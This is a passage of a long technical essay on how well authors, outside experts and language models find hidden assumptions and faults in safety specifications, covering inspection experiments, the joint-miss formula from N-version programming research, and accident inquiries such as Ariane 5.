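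Engineers usually describe a reviewer's independence as technical, managerial and financial. Technical independence mainly helps the reviewer notice errors the author missed, while managerial and financial independence mainly reduce the reviewer's incentive to overlook problems. A well-paid former colleague of the author may miss the same errors and have a reason not to report others.

To find out whether authors are unwilling to look for faults in their own documents or unable to see them, an organisation could give them an extra day and a reward for each fault they find. If the authors then found many, they probably had reasons not to look before. If outsiders still found many more in the same number of hours, the authors probably could not see those faults. Most organisations would presumably find both problems.

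The leniency in the study by Trouche and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into either category. The participants were able to see the flaw, and they had no deadline to meet or career to protect, though pride may have played a part. Almost any other reader could correct for this leniency, as long as they don't think of the argument as their own.

### Waiting, checklists and imagined failure

Outside experts are expensive, and the simplest cheaper alternative is for authors to wait before reviewing their own work. The proofreading experiments suggest that authors would find more slips once the text is less fresh in their minds. But an author who waits still has the same knowledge and the same gaps in it. Camerer and colleagues point out that people looking back tend to exaggerate how much they knew at the time. An author who re-reads her specification after a year may therefore believe she had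 foreseen a problem when she hadn't, unless she kept a dated list of her assumptions.

Reading aloud is another easy way to catch slips. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022) reports on a study that compared reading aloud with silent reading and with a deliberately hard-to-read font, and recommends reading aloud based on the result. However, this method seems unlikely to reveal an author's false beliefs, such as one about the weather.

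A checklist helps people remember steps that somebody already knows about. The programmers at Vidant had none, and an entry about hiding the anaesthetists' drugs from nurses might well have prevented the overdose. But people may assume a checklist is complete. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without three of the branches, including the ignition system. Based on the first group's figures, they should have attributed about 47 percent to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also made too little allowance for the missing causes.

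This directly tests the claim by Harel and colleagues that people who study a diagram fail to notice when a whole aspect is absent. It also means that a checklist could make things worse if the people who wrote the specification also write the checklist, because they will probably leave out the same things they forgot in the document. An outsider who works through that checklist is then likely to miss them too.

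The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the **premortem** in 2007. Before a project starts, its leader tells the team to suppose that it has failed badly, and each member writes down why. Part of the appeal is that people with doubts get permission to voice them, so the method may do more to overcome reluctance to speak up than to help people notice problems they had missed.

The evidence for the premortem is thinner than its popularity suggests. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the future*, found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. The experiment didn't test whether the reasons were right, though popular accounts often turn the result into a claim that imagining failure makes people about 30 percent better at identifying the right ones. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic,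 and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that people have found the fault, and a team is unlikely to imagine a failure whose cause none of its members knows about.

An author could combine these methods in an afternoon, and that may be enough to catch slips and forgotten steps. None of the experiments compared these methods with an outside reviewer who spent the same time on the same document.

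## Experiments on who finds faults in requirements documents

For decades, software researchers have given people requirements documents with known faults and counted how many each person finds. A requirements document states what a piece of software must do. It resembles a safety specification, although much of it may have nothing to do with safety. The readers had not written the documents, so the results can show which outsiders find more faults and whether a method of reading helps them, but not whether an outsider does better than the author.

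### Planted faults

Software engineers call an organised reading of this kind an inspection. In the usual procedure, which Porter and Votta describe in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, several reviewers search all or part of the document separately, then meet with the author to collect what they found. Experimenters use a document whose faults they know, usually because they planted them. A reviewer's detection rate is the share of these faults that she reports. A reviewer who reports 7 of 29 faults has a rate of 24 percent.

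In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues tested software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve took part in a pilot in November 1994, and 14 others took part in a second run in June 1995. They read two general documents, about a bank teller machine (17 pages, 29 planted faults) and a parking garage (16 pages, 27 faults), and two about NASA flight software (15 faults each). Two people marked each review without knowing which method the reader had used.

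A planted fault differs from a hidden assumption because the experimenter knows about it, and it may also be easier to find. Before the second run, the researchers made sure that the general description at the start of each document was entirely correct, so that readers could check the detailed requirements against it. A reader of the A320's landing logic would have had no such help, because if the document didn't mention water on the runway, nothing in it would contradict a requirement about wheel speed.

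The scoring also gives readers no credit for noticing a real problem that isn't on the experimenters' list. The NASA pilot showed that such problems exist when it revealed a few inconsistencies the researchers had not planted.

### Reading with a method

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared three ways of reading requirements documents written in a formal notation for control systems. Some readers had no set method, some had a checklist, and some used scenarios, which are step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault, such as inconsistent data types, violations of safety properties, or ambiguous and missing information. Scenario readers found about 35 percent more faults than the others, and they were no worse at finding faults outside their assigned class. Readers with a checklist did no better than readers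 with no set method.

Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with professional developers and found the same advantage for scenarios, but Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio found no evidence of it when they repeated the experiment in 1997. The 35 percent figure is probably closer to the best an organisation could hope for than to what it should expect.

The NASA experiment tested a related method, perspective-based reading, in which each reader takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document. A "tester" invents tests for each requirement, a "designer" sketches a design, and a "user" writes a user's manual. Each also answers questions while doing this. The tester, for example, asks whether a programmer could read the requirement differently, whether the test would give the right value in the right units, and whether the requirement makes sense given what she knows about the application.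 The last question is most likely to expose a false belief about the world, and its answer depends on what the reader knows.

Every developer first reviewed two documents in the usual NASA way. Two days later, each learned one of the three viewpoints and used it to review two more documents. The table shows the average percentage of planted faults found, as recorded by Basili and colleagues.

| Run and documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, assigned viewpoint | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, one per viewpoint |
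|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 20.6 | 24.9 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| 1994, NASA | 13.6 | 13.4 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| 1995, general | 24.6 | 32.1 | 48.2 | 62.4 |
| 1995, NASA | 47.2 | 51.2 | 79.3 | 85.3 |

The researchers formed the groups of three on paper, by merging the lists of faults for every possible trio and taking the average; the members never met as a group. Because the same person appears in many trios, an ordinary significance test would not work, so the researchers calculated how often chance alone would produce such a large advantage. Twelve readers can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways. For the general documents in 1994, the real split had the 61st largest advantage, which gives a *p*-value of 0.066. In 1995 it ranked second out of 3,003 (*p* = 0.0007), and the smaller gain on the NASA documents was also significant (*p* = 0.039). For single readers, only the gain on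 the general documents in 1995 was significant.

For attestation, the low detection rates matter more than the differences between methods. In 1995, a professional developer using her usual method on a general document found about a quarter of the planted faults. If she had then signed it, she would have vouched for a document with about 20 planted faults still in it. The faults were artificial and she had only a couple of hours, but a busy expert may not spend much longer on a real specification.

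In the pilot, individual readers found under 14 percent of the faults in the NASA documents with either method. The next year's readers found 47 percent with the usual method and 51 percent with an assigned viewpoint. In between, the researchers had shortened the documents, added a practice session before each one, and moved the readers from their own desks, where the telephone rang, to a classroom. The readers were also different people, and nobody can tell which change helped most. Still, the increase was several times larger than any difference the choice of method made.

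The case for assigned viewpoints is weaker than the 1995 figures suggest. Everyone used the usual method first, and no control group used it twice, so part of the gain may come from practice. In a later experiment, researchers found no significant difference between the faults covered by the three viewpoints, and concluded that combining viewpoints may not cover more faults than using one. They estimated that 30 readers were enough to detect even a fairly small difference.

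It may also be hard to adopt a viewpoint on request. In one of the NASA documents in 1995, 8 of the 15 faults were found by readers from every one of the three viewpoints, so the viewpoints overlapped heavily. In the bank machine document, only 5 of 29 were. Several developers said that with the NASA documents, whose subject they knew, they were tempted to return to their usual way of reading. One wrote, "I reverted to what I normally do." A pharmacist asked to read a drug library "as a nurse" might do the same.

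### Experience, education and ignorance

Basili and colleagues found that NASA developers' years of experience in the role they were reading from poorly predicted their fault detection rates, with no correlation above 0.35. Some of the less experienced developers did better, perhaps because they followed the new method more closely. But with 14 people, even a correlation of 0.5 would not have been statistically significant, so experience may have helped more than the data could show.

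Carver (2003), in *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections*, points out that inspectors' results vary widely even when they use the same technique. Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, looked for the reasons in an experiment with more than 70 professionals at Microsoft. Inspectors whose degrees were unrelated to computer science found significantly more faults than computer science graduates. Higher degrees and years in industry made no significant difference. Carver and colleagues report that experience writing requirements was the only kind of experience that did.

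Albayrak and Carver (2014) repeated the experiment with 69 developers at three companies in Turkey, and again those with software-related degrees were less effective. Few results in this field have held up among professionals in two countries. The cause is less clear. A computer scientist may start to design the program as she reads, and fill gaps in the text without noticing. Or software companies may hire a historian or a physicist only if they are exceptionally good at something else, such as careful reading. In that case, an organisation would gain little by simply picking reviewers without computing degrees.

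Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, goes further and argues for including people who know nothing about the subject. In *The Impact of Domain Knowledge on the Effectiveness of Requirements Idea Generation*, Berry accepts that knowing a domain makes a problem easier to understand. But someone who knows it well can also fall for its tacit assumptions. An outsider has to ask what a term means or why a step is needed, and the answer may be something nobody had written down. At Vidant, a person who had never seen an infusion pump might have asked the pharmacy's programmer to show her what the nurses see. This fits the earnings experiment in the previous section, in which the students who hadn't seen the answer judged other people's knowledge without bias.

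Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, asked which mix of people who do and don't know the domain makes the best team. In his 2014 doctoral thesis of the same title, Niknafs calls the results of the controlled experiments "not conclusive", though they gave some support to mixed teams, as did a case study. His main conclusion is that a team works better if it includes someone who doesn't know the domain but has a background in computer science or software engineering.

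This seems to contradict the Microsoft result, in which inspectors with computing degrees found fewer faults, but the tasks were different. Berry and Niknafs studied how teams come up with ideas for requirements, which is closer to writing a document than to checking one. Their outsider also had teammates who knew the domain. A software engineer in that position can turn a colleague's knowledge into precise requirements, whereas an inspector who works alone has no one to ask. This could reconcile the findings, but nobody seems to have tested it.

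Some evidence also favours domain knowledge. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, postgraduate students interviewed a client about a planned system and then wrote down its requirements. Only some of the systems came from domains they knew. Neither the experiment nor its repetition alone showed a significant benefit of domain knowledge, but the two combined showed a small one. Who the students interviewed had a big influence. If inspections are similar, a reviewer's access to someone who can answer her questions may matter as much as what she already knows.

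Together these studies weaken the claim that every reviewer must be a domain expert. They don't support doing without experts, because most of them measured faults that a reader could find, at least in part, by comparing one passage with another. Some hidden assumptions can be found only with domain knowledge. A complete novice could have asked how an A320's computers detect that the aircraft has landed, but if told that they check whether the wheels are turning, she could not have known that the wheels may not turn on a wet runway. The reviewer has to know this herself or learn it from someone who does, such as a pilot.

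"Relevant expertise" is too vague a criterion for choosing a non-author reviewer. Someone who is persistent and doesn't mind looking ignorant may be the best reviewer for finding assumptions that insiders share and could state if asked. But a reviewer needs experience of conditions the project team has never met to find assumptions that are false in those conditions. Job titles and years of service are weak evidence of either such experience or the right temperament. An organisation could instead plant a few faults in an old specification and see which candidates find them, although this would mainly test careful reading.

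### Starting from the author's document

Expertise did little to help the mechanics notice the missing branch in the fault-tree experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. A question about ignition would presumably have reminded them of it at once, but the diagram directed their attention to the causes it listed.

A reviewer who begins with the author's specification is in much the same position. She can check every listed hazard competently and still not think of the one the author left out, even if she would have named it at once starting from a blank sheet. Her independence from the author's department and who pays her make little difference, because she is still working from a document that omits the hazard.

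Perspective-based reading only partly solves the problem. The reader has to produce something of her own, which is better than passively agreeing with each paragraph, but a reader in the tester's role invents tests for each requirement, so she won't invent one for a requirement that is missing. Writing a user's manual might work better, since someone who describes a whole working day with the system will eventually reach a situation that the requirements document doesn't cover. The NASA experiment was too small to settle this. It is probably safest to collect hazards from other sources, such as incident reports and the people who use the system, before opening the specification.

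In one experiment, AI coding agents rarely filled in the security requirements that their specifications omitted. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six agents 450 programming tasks based on 150 real security vulnerabilities. The specifications described what the software should do but deliberately left out security. The agents' code worked on between 74 and 91 percent of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1 percent.

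The agents made up for some kinds of omission unprompted far more often than others. Across all six agents, code was working and secure in 34.3 percent of attempts where the danger was a memory error, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but in only 0.7 percent where the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. Buffer checks are part of writing good code anywhere, but somebody has to state the policy on who may see which data.

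Wu and colleagues then added one sentence asking for secure code and reran four of the agents. Three improved by 15 to 22 percentage points but still almost never protected information properly. AI agents that write code are a poor model for human experts who review documents, so this result is at most a hint. It suggests that a general instruction to "look for anything missing" would help a reviewer find omissions that her professional habits cover, but would help much less with rules specific to one hospital or airline.

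### An imaging expert reviews a requirements document

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows how many faults a document contains, so a review that finds few or no faults is hard to interpret. Smith, Sayari Nejad and Wassyng (2019) give an example in *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases*. They studied 3dfim+, a small program that helps researchers analyse brain scans by measuring how closely the signal at each point in the brain follows an expected pattern. They built an assurance case, structured like a safety case, to argue that the program's output is correct. Because the existing documentation was incomplete, they wrote a new requirements document and asked an expert to review it. He had an engineering degree and over ten years of experience in medical imaging.

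The expert answered all of the set questions. The document stayed mostly the same, though the discussion with him led the team to clarify some symbols, such as the one for the natural numbers.

More serious gaps in the program's original documentation came to light in other ways:

- Tests revealed that the original manual did not fully explain the coordinate system. The team had written a second program to check the results, and for a long time the two disagreed because they numbered the points of the brain differently.
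- The manual also failed to explain how the program ranks tied values. There are several conventions, and the team had to read the source code to find out which one it used.
- The program assumes that the data fit a particular statistical model, but neither the manual nor the program warned users to check this. The team noticed when they tried to argue, as a step in the assurance case, that users would supply valid data. They doubt that they would have asked the question otherwise.

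This doesn't prove that the expert's review was poor. Smith and colleagues added the coordinate system to the new document after they had trouble with the tests, and they don't report whether he read the document before or after that change. If he read it afterwards, that omission was no longer there to find. But the people who wrote the document also wrote the questions, which would not have helped him much with omissions. One asked whether all the symbols in a formula were defined and another whether the definition of ranking was clear, so both were about the clarity of what was already on the page.

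The team believed that their ignorance of brain imaging had helped them, because they had to learn the subject as they built the argument and had no stake in the program being correct. This is an example of what Berry argued, though it is the team's own assessment. They also expected an expert reviewer to take on more work if he cared about the project's success than if it was a purely academic exercise. This is a problem for outside review, because a reviewer with nothing to gain from approval may also have little reason to spend a week looking for faults.

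### Five security experts and a rule set

Wu and colleagues also had five security experts review the specifications in their benchmark. An AI model had drafted the specifications, and a second AI agent had corrected them. The experts checked every clause, with one expert responsible for each scenario, and spent 20 to 45 minutes per scenario. They followed written rules listing the defects to look for: a clause that required the insecure design, a clause that gave away the fix, a missing or unreachable interface, and details copied from the hidden tests.

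To see how consistent these judgements were, a second expert independently reviewed 30 of the tasks. The two experts agreed on at least 28 of them (more than 93 percent) and settled the rest by discussion. This figure measures only agreement, so a defect that both experts overlooked would not lower it.

The experts' rate of agreement may not even show that they were consistent. Suppose each expert approved 95 percent of the tasks at random, without reading them. Two experts would still agree on about 90 percent of the tasks (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The more documents reviewers approve, the more they agree by chance, and in this project they probably approved most. Expert review and automatic checks together removed only 13 of the 267 scenarios at this stage, although the experts must have objected more often than that, because they also rewrote some specifications. Agreement on *which*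 tasks were defective would have been more informative than overall agreement.

The shared rules also make verdicts more uniform. This is useful when five people divide up the work, but two experts who look for the same four defects will tend to overlook the same fifth one. To estimate how many defects the experts missed, the team would have needed tasks with known faults, as in the inspection experiments.

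A later check found some problems that the experts had let through. On all 762 remaining tasks, the team ran an agent that made no changes. It should have failed both the functional and the security tests every time, but on eight tasks it did not. In most of these, the software could not start without the missing code, so the simulated attack failed and the program passed the security test. The experts' rules for reviewing specifications didn't cover this kind of fault.

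## How much a second reviewer adds when blind spots are shared

The inspection experiments measured how many faults a reader finds. An organisation that pays for an outside review also needs to know how many of those faults the author had missed, because a reviewer who finds only what the author already found adds nothing. Two people who are both good at noticing hidden assumptions can still leave many in the document if they tend to overlook the same ones.

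### The joint-miss formula

Number the assumptions that a specification depends on, and call any one of them *i*. Let *a*(*i*) be the probability that the author misses assumption *i*, and *r*(*i*) the probability that the reviewer also misses it when she reads a document that leaves it out. Both miss it with probability *a*(*i*) × *r*(*i*). Averaged over all the assumptions, the share that both miss is

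mean(*a* × *r*) = mean(*a*) × mean(*r*) + cov(*a*, *r*)

The covariance, cov(*a*, *r*), is the average of (*a*(*i*) − mean(*a*)) × (*r*(*i*) − mean(*r*)). Multiplying out the brackets and averaging gives mean(*a* × *r*) − mean(*a*) × mean(*r*), which rearranges to the formula. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss what the author misses, and negative if she tends to catch it. If it is zero, their misses are statistically independent, regardless of who employs or pays the reviewer.

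Suppose half the assumptions behind a drug library concern software and half concern conditions on the ward. A pharmacist who programs the library misses 20 percent of the software assumptions and 80 percent of the ward assumptions, so she misses 50 percent overall. The table pairs her with five possible reviewers.

| Reviewer | Misses on software | Misses on the ward | Misses overall | Both miss |
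|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague with the same background | 20% | 80% | 50% | 34% |
| Generalist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Nurse with the opposite pattern | 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Less careful nurse | 90% | 30% | 60% | 21% |
| Outsider who notices little | 100% | 80% | 90% | 42% |

The first three reviewers would find the same number of assumptions in a test. But of every 50 assumptions the pharmacist missed, her colleague finds 16 and the nurse finds 34. Even the less careful nurse is a better choice than the colleague. A second reviewer also has to find enough assumptions overall. The outsider's covariance with the pharmacist is slightly negative, but the outsider finds so few assumptions that the colleague would be more useful.

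The formula also applies to repeated reviews. If the colleague reviews the unchanged document again the next year, and reads it as freshly as the first time, 26 percent of the assumptions remain hidden. If the nurse does the second review instead, 8 percent remain hidden. A returning reviewer may leave more than 26 percent hidden, because she remembers approving the text.

### Where the formula comes from

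The formula came from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a vote decides the output. If two versions failed independently, each once in a thousand cases, they would fail together once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee this. They imagined everyone who might have written the program, and defined θ(*x*) as the proportion whose versions would fail on input *x*. If we pick two of these programmers at random, both versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, the average is

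mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)

The variance in difficulty across inputs can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly as often as predicted only if practically every input is equally difficult. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too, even if the programmers had no contact.

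Shared blind spots can greatly reduce what a second reviewer adds. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which an average program fails in 58 of 10,000 cases. If two such programs failed independently, they would fail together in about 0.3 of 10,000 cases, but in the model they fail together in 37. The second program therefore prevents about a third of the failures instead of nearly all of them.

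Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, modeled teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. What is hard with one method may be easy with another, so each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance of a single θ. This covariance can be negative, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming that for a real system. They thought it more realistic to expect a positive covariance, smaller than if both teams used the same method. They also wrote that such considerations justify having people with diverse expertise review requirements.

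*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to ways of finding faults in a single program. That is close to a review, but reviewing a specification differs in several respects.

Programmers in these models work in isolation, but a reviewer reads the author's document, which may draw her attention away from what it omits. So *r*(*i*) has to be her miss rate when she is reading that document. An organisation that tested her without it would probably overestimate how much she will find.

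The formula also assumes that the author will fix a problem if even one reviewer notices it. That assumption fails when a panel decides by majority, because a nurse who is the only one to see the problem will be outvoted. Littlewood and colleagues point out that with two-out-of-three voting, greater diversity can make a system less reliable.

The formula counts every assumption equally, though some matter far more than others. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeat their calculation, weighting each fault by how often it makes the program fail. For a safety specification, it would make sense to also weight each assumption by the harm it could cause.

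The biggest practical difficulty is that nobody knows *a*(*i*) for a real specification. Estimating it would require many authors to write the same document, and a complete list of what they could have missed. An organisation can use the formula to help choose a reviewer, but not to work out how many assumptions are still hidden after she signs.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with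 a reference program's.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, more than one version failed. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the answers differ in borderline cases. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of 0 degrees between the points but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson blame neither fault on the specification. The cosine fault in particular looks like a hidden assumption that separate people made for the same reason.

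Distance didn't prevent shared faults, since all those the researchers had analysed involved versions from both universities, which are on opposite coasts. Experience didn't reliably prevent them either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience had faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

Littlewood and colleagues note that the average three-version system in the experiment, deciding by majority vote, was about ten times as reliable as the average single version, although the experiment is sometimes taken as proof that separate versions are useless. Some three-version systems were still worse than some single programs. Likewise, a second reviewer may help on average but add nothing to a particular document.

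Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment was too small to allow much diversity, that the student programmers' work was casual and poorly tested, and that a stricter process at UCLA had produced few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA had counted identical faults rather than how often versions failed together, and had apparently never tested for independence. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms in such detail that its versions had practically the same design. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, involving one of the critics, that had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

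The reply is one side's account of a bitter dispute. It is persuasive on the narrow question of independence, because it rests on a statistical test and the critics offered none. But the programmers were students and the longest program had about a thousand lines, so the size of the effect may be different in professional work.

Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch the slips peculiar to one programmer, while common misconceptions survive. If the same is true of specifications, an author's own checks mainly remove the assumptions that anyone would notice. The remaining assumptions are harder to notice, so a reviewer may find a smaller share of them than of planted faults.

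### Measuring overlap between people who look for faults

Littlewood and colleagues estimated the covariance from an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs. The data cover 27 "checkers", who read the code, and 36 "testers", who ran it. The table shows the percentage of faults missed.

| | One checker | One tester | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
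|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 41.2 | 47.2 | 23.5 | 28.2 | 19.9 | 19.4 |
| Program 2 | 44.0 | 49.3 | 25.3 | 32.9 | 17.9 | 21.7 |

In both programs, a checker and a tester together miss fewer faults than two checkers, although a tester alone does worse than a checker alone. In the second program, the mixed pair also misses fewer faults than it would if the two reviewers' misses were independent. In that program, 15 percent of the checkers and 94 percent of the testers missed one fault, while 81 percent of the checkers and 28 percent of the testers missed another.

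The researchers didn't pair any checkers with testers. They calculated the figures for pairs by multiplying the two miss rates for each fault, which assumes that the two people don't influence each other. Each program had only eight faults, so the negative covariance in the second program could also be an accident of which faults the researchers planted.

Checkers and testers tended to miss different kinds of faults. Four of the 16 faults involved labels that translate a train's permitted route into a form the computer can read. Checkers missed 70 percent of these and testers 29 percent. On the remaining faults, checkers missed 33 percent and testers 55 percent. Signalling engineers also made mistakes with these labels when they independently checked each other's work. A company that knows of such a weakness needs no other estimate to choose a different kind of check for that part of the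 document.

In N-fold inspection, which Martin and Tsai proposed in 1990, several teams of the same kind inspect the same requirements document separately, and a moderator merges their lists of faults. Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, gave nine teams a document with planted faults. Single teams found a small share of the faults, and merging their lists clearly increased the number found.

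The NASA reading experiment in the previous section allows a rough estimate of how far such gains fall short of independence. In 1995, one developer using the usual method found 24.6 percent of the faults in a general document. Three independent readers at that rate would find 57 percent, but the real trios found 48 percent. When each reader took a different viewpoint, the trios found 62 percent, compared with the 69 percent that independence predicts. The real trios fell short in all eight comparisons that the data allow, by 3 to 9 percentage points, and the shortfall was smaller with assigned viewpoints for every set of documents. The viewpoints may therefore have reduced the overlap between readers a little, although the later experiment on viewpoints casts doubt on this.

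Each additional reviewer of the same kind adds less than the last. If nine people all had the pharmacist's pattern of misses, together they would leave 7 percent of the assumptions hidden, compared with 0.2 percent if their misses were independent. Littlewood and colleagues prove that when several methods are equally good, alone and in combination, spreading the effort over them as evenly as possible is best. An organisation that can afford five reviews and knows three equally good kinds of reviewer should therefore use two reviewers of one kind, two of another and one of the third, rather than three of one kind and one of each other kind.

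### Language models as reviewers

Cost has always limited this sort of diversity. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started to create many versions from one specification. An organisation could likewise use models to run a hundred reviews of a document for less than one consultant's fee. Whether the extra reviews help depends on the covariance between them, meaning how much they tend to miss the same flaws.

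An early trial by Harel and colleagues in 2023 shows what such a reviewer might miss. They asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, for the equations of a pendulum's motion and the assumptions behind them. It listed 13 assumptions, including a small angle, no friction and a rigid rod, but left out that the pivot stays fixed and that the pendulum swings in a single plane. When they asked about those two points directly in a separate trial, it answered correctly. The model could supply the relevant facts but didn't do so in response to a general request, a failure similar to that of the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment.

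The researchers suggested always adding questions about which points are fixed and how many dimensions the problem has. These questions would help with the next mechanical system, but a person first had to notice that they were missing.

In another trial they gave ChatGPT four ways to distinguish a vehicle's states, such as moving or standing and parked or in use, and asked for more. It suggested ten, including wet or icy roads, worn tyres and a tired driver. A similar list for the A320's landing logic might have prompted somebody to ask about a wet runway. But the prompt helped the model by explaining that coarse divisions can make people overlook important variables. These informal trials used a model that is now long out of date and had no human reviewer for comparison, so they show only that the idea was feasible.

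Disagreement between models can point to faults in a specification even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues studied the documents in which AI developers set out how their models should behave. They generated situations in which two legitimate principles conflict, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong divergence predicted problems in the specifications, including contradictions and ambiguous passages.

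Comparing several models' responses to a specification helps find ambiguous rules, because the models may interpret them differently. It works much less well for an assumption that every model shares, since the models then respond alike and nothing draws attention to the gap. In the 1980s, some engineers proposed treating a program's output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Knight and Leveson objected because two versions can share a fault and agree on a wrong output.

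Language models seem to share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even across companies. The study measured errors on benchmark questions rather than hidden assumptions, and part of the agreement may come from wrong answers that anyone might find plausible. Still, the finding makes it risky to treat a second company's model as an independent reviewer.

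Finding defeaters in a safety case is closer to the work of a non-author reviewer. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked language models for defeaters in the assurance cases of two systems. The models found some that experts had already identified and proposed other feasible ones. Two systems are too few to estimate a miss rate. Even a high score would not show whether the models found the defeaters that the people who wrote the case had missed, and how much the models add depends on finding those.

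### When the author wrote with a similar model

Many authors now draft with a language model, and a similar model may then review the result. In the worst case, the model detects the same assumptions on every run and never detects the others. If it wrote the document alone and missed half the assumptions, its review will miss the same half, however many times it is run. In practice its output varies between runs, so repeated reviews will find some missing assumptions, but mostly those it missed by chance. If a human author also worked on the draft, she may have added assumptions the model left out. Any still missing are then ones that both of them missed, and a similar model seems a poor choice for finding them.

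A reviewing model could still miss different problems than the author if it gets different information. The hospital might first give it incident reports and nurses' complaints, ask it to list what could go wrong, and only then give it the drug library. Giving the model different information may matter more than which company built it, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

A language model is also not automatically independent of the author's management. It has no career at stake, but someone writes the prompt and decides which of its comments to pass on. If that person is the author, they may withhold awkward comments. The comments also take time to check, and the joint-miss formula doesn't account for false alarms. If a model lists 300 possible assumptions and only four are important, a busy engineer may end up no better informed. A person still has to judge the list and sign the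 attestation.

An organisation could measure the overlap in blind spots directly by taking old specifications whose hidden assumptions later came to light, checking which of those assumptions the drafting model misses, and then counting how many of the missed ones the reviewing model finds. Famous accidents would make a poor test, because a model that mentions wet runways when it reads the A320's landing logic may have reports on the Warsaw accident in its training data. The organisation's own unpublished incidents would be fairer, provided nobody has included them in the prompt.

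## What accident inquiries say about reviews that failed

Most of the experiments so far used planted faults, so nobody came to harm if a reader missed one. Accident inquiries examine real reviews, and the investigators know which assumption turned out to be false. Three inquiries describe how reviewers let through a problem that led to an accident. Reviewers of the Ariane 5 rocket examined the specification of a navigation unit and the written reasons behind its software. Reviewers of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, examined a safety case, and reviewers of the Boeing 737 MAX examined the material Boeing gave the regulator for certification.

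### A value range from Ariane 4

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The heads of the European and French space agencies appointed a board of nine to find out why. The board concluded in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) that software carried over from Ariane 4 had shut down both of the rocket's navigation units.

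Each unit measured which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. Before launch, part of its software aligned it by working out which way was down and which was north. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the crew could resume it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The crew used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

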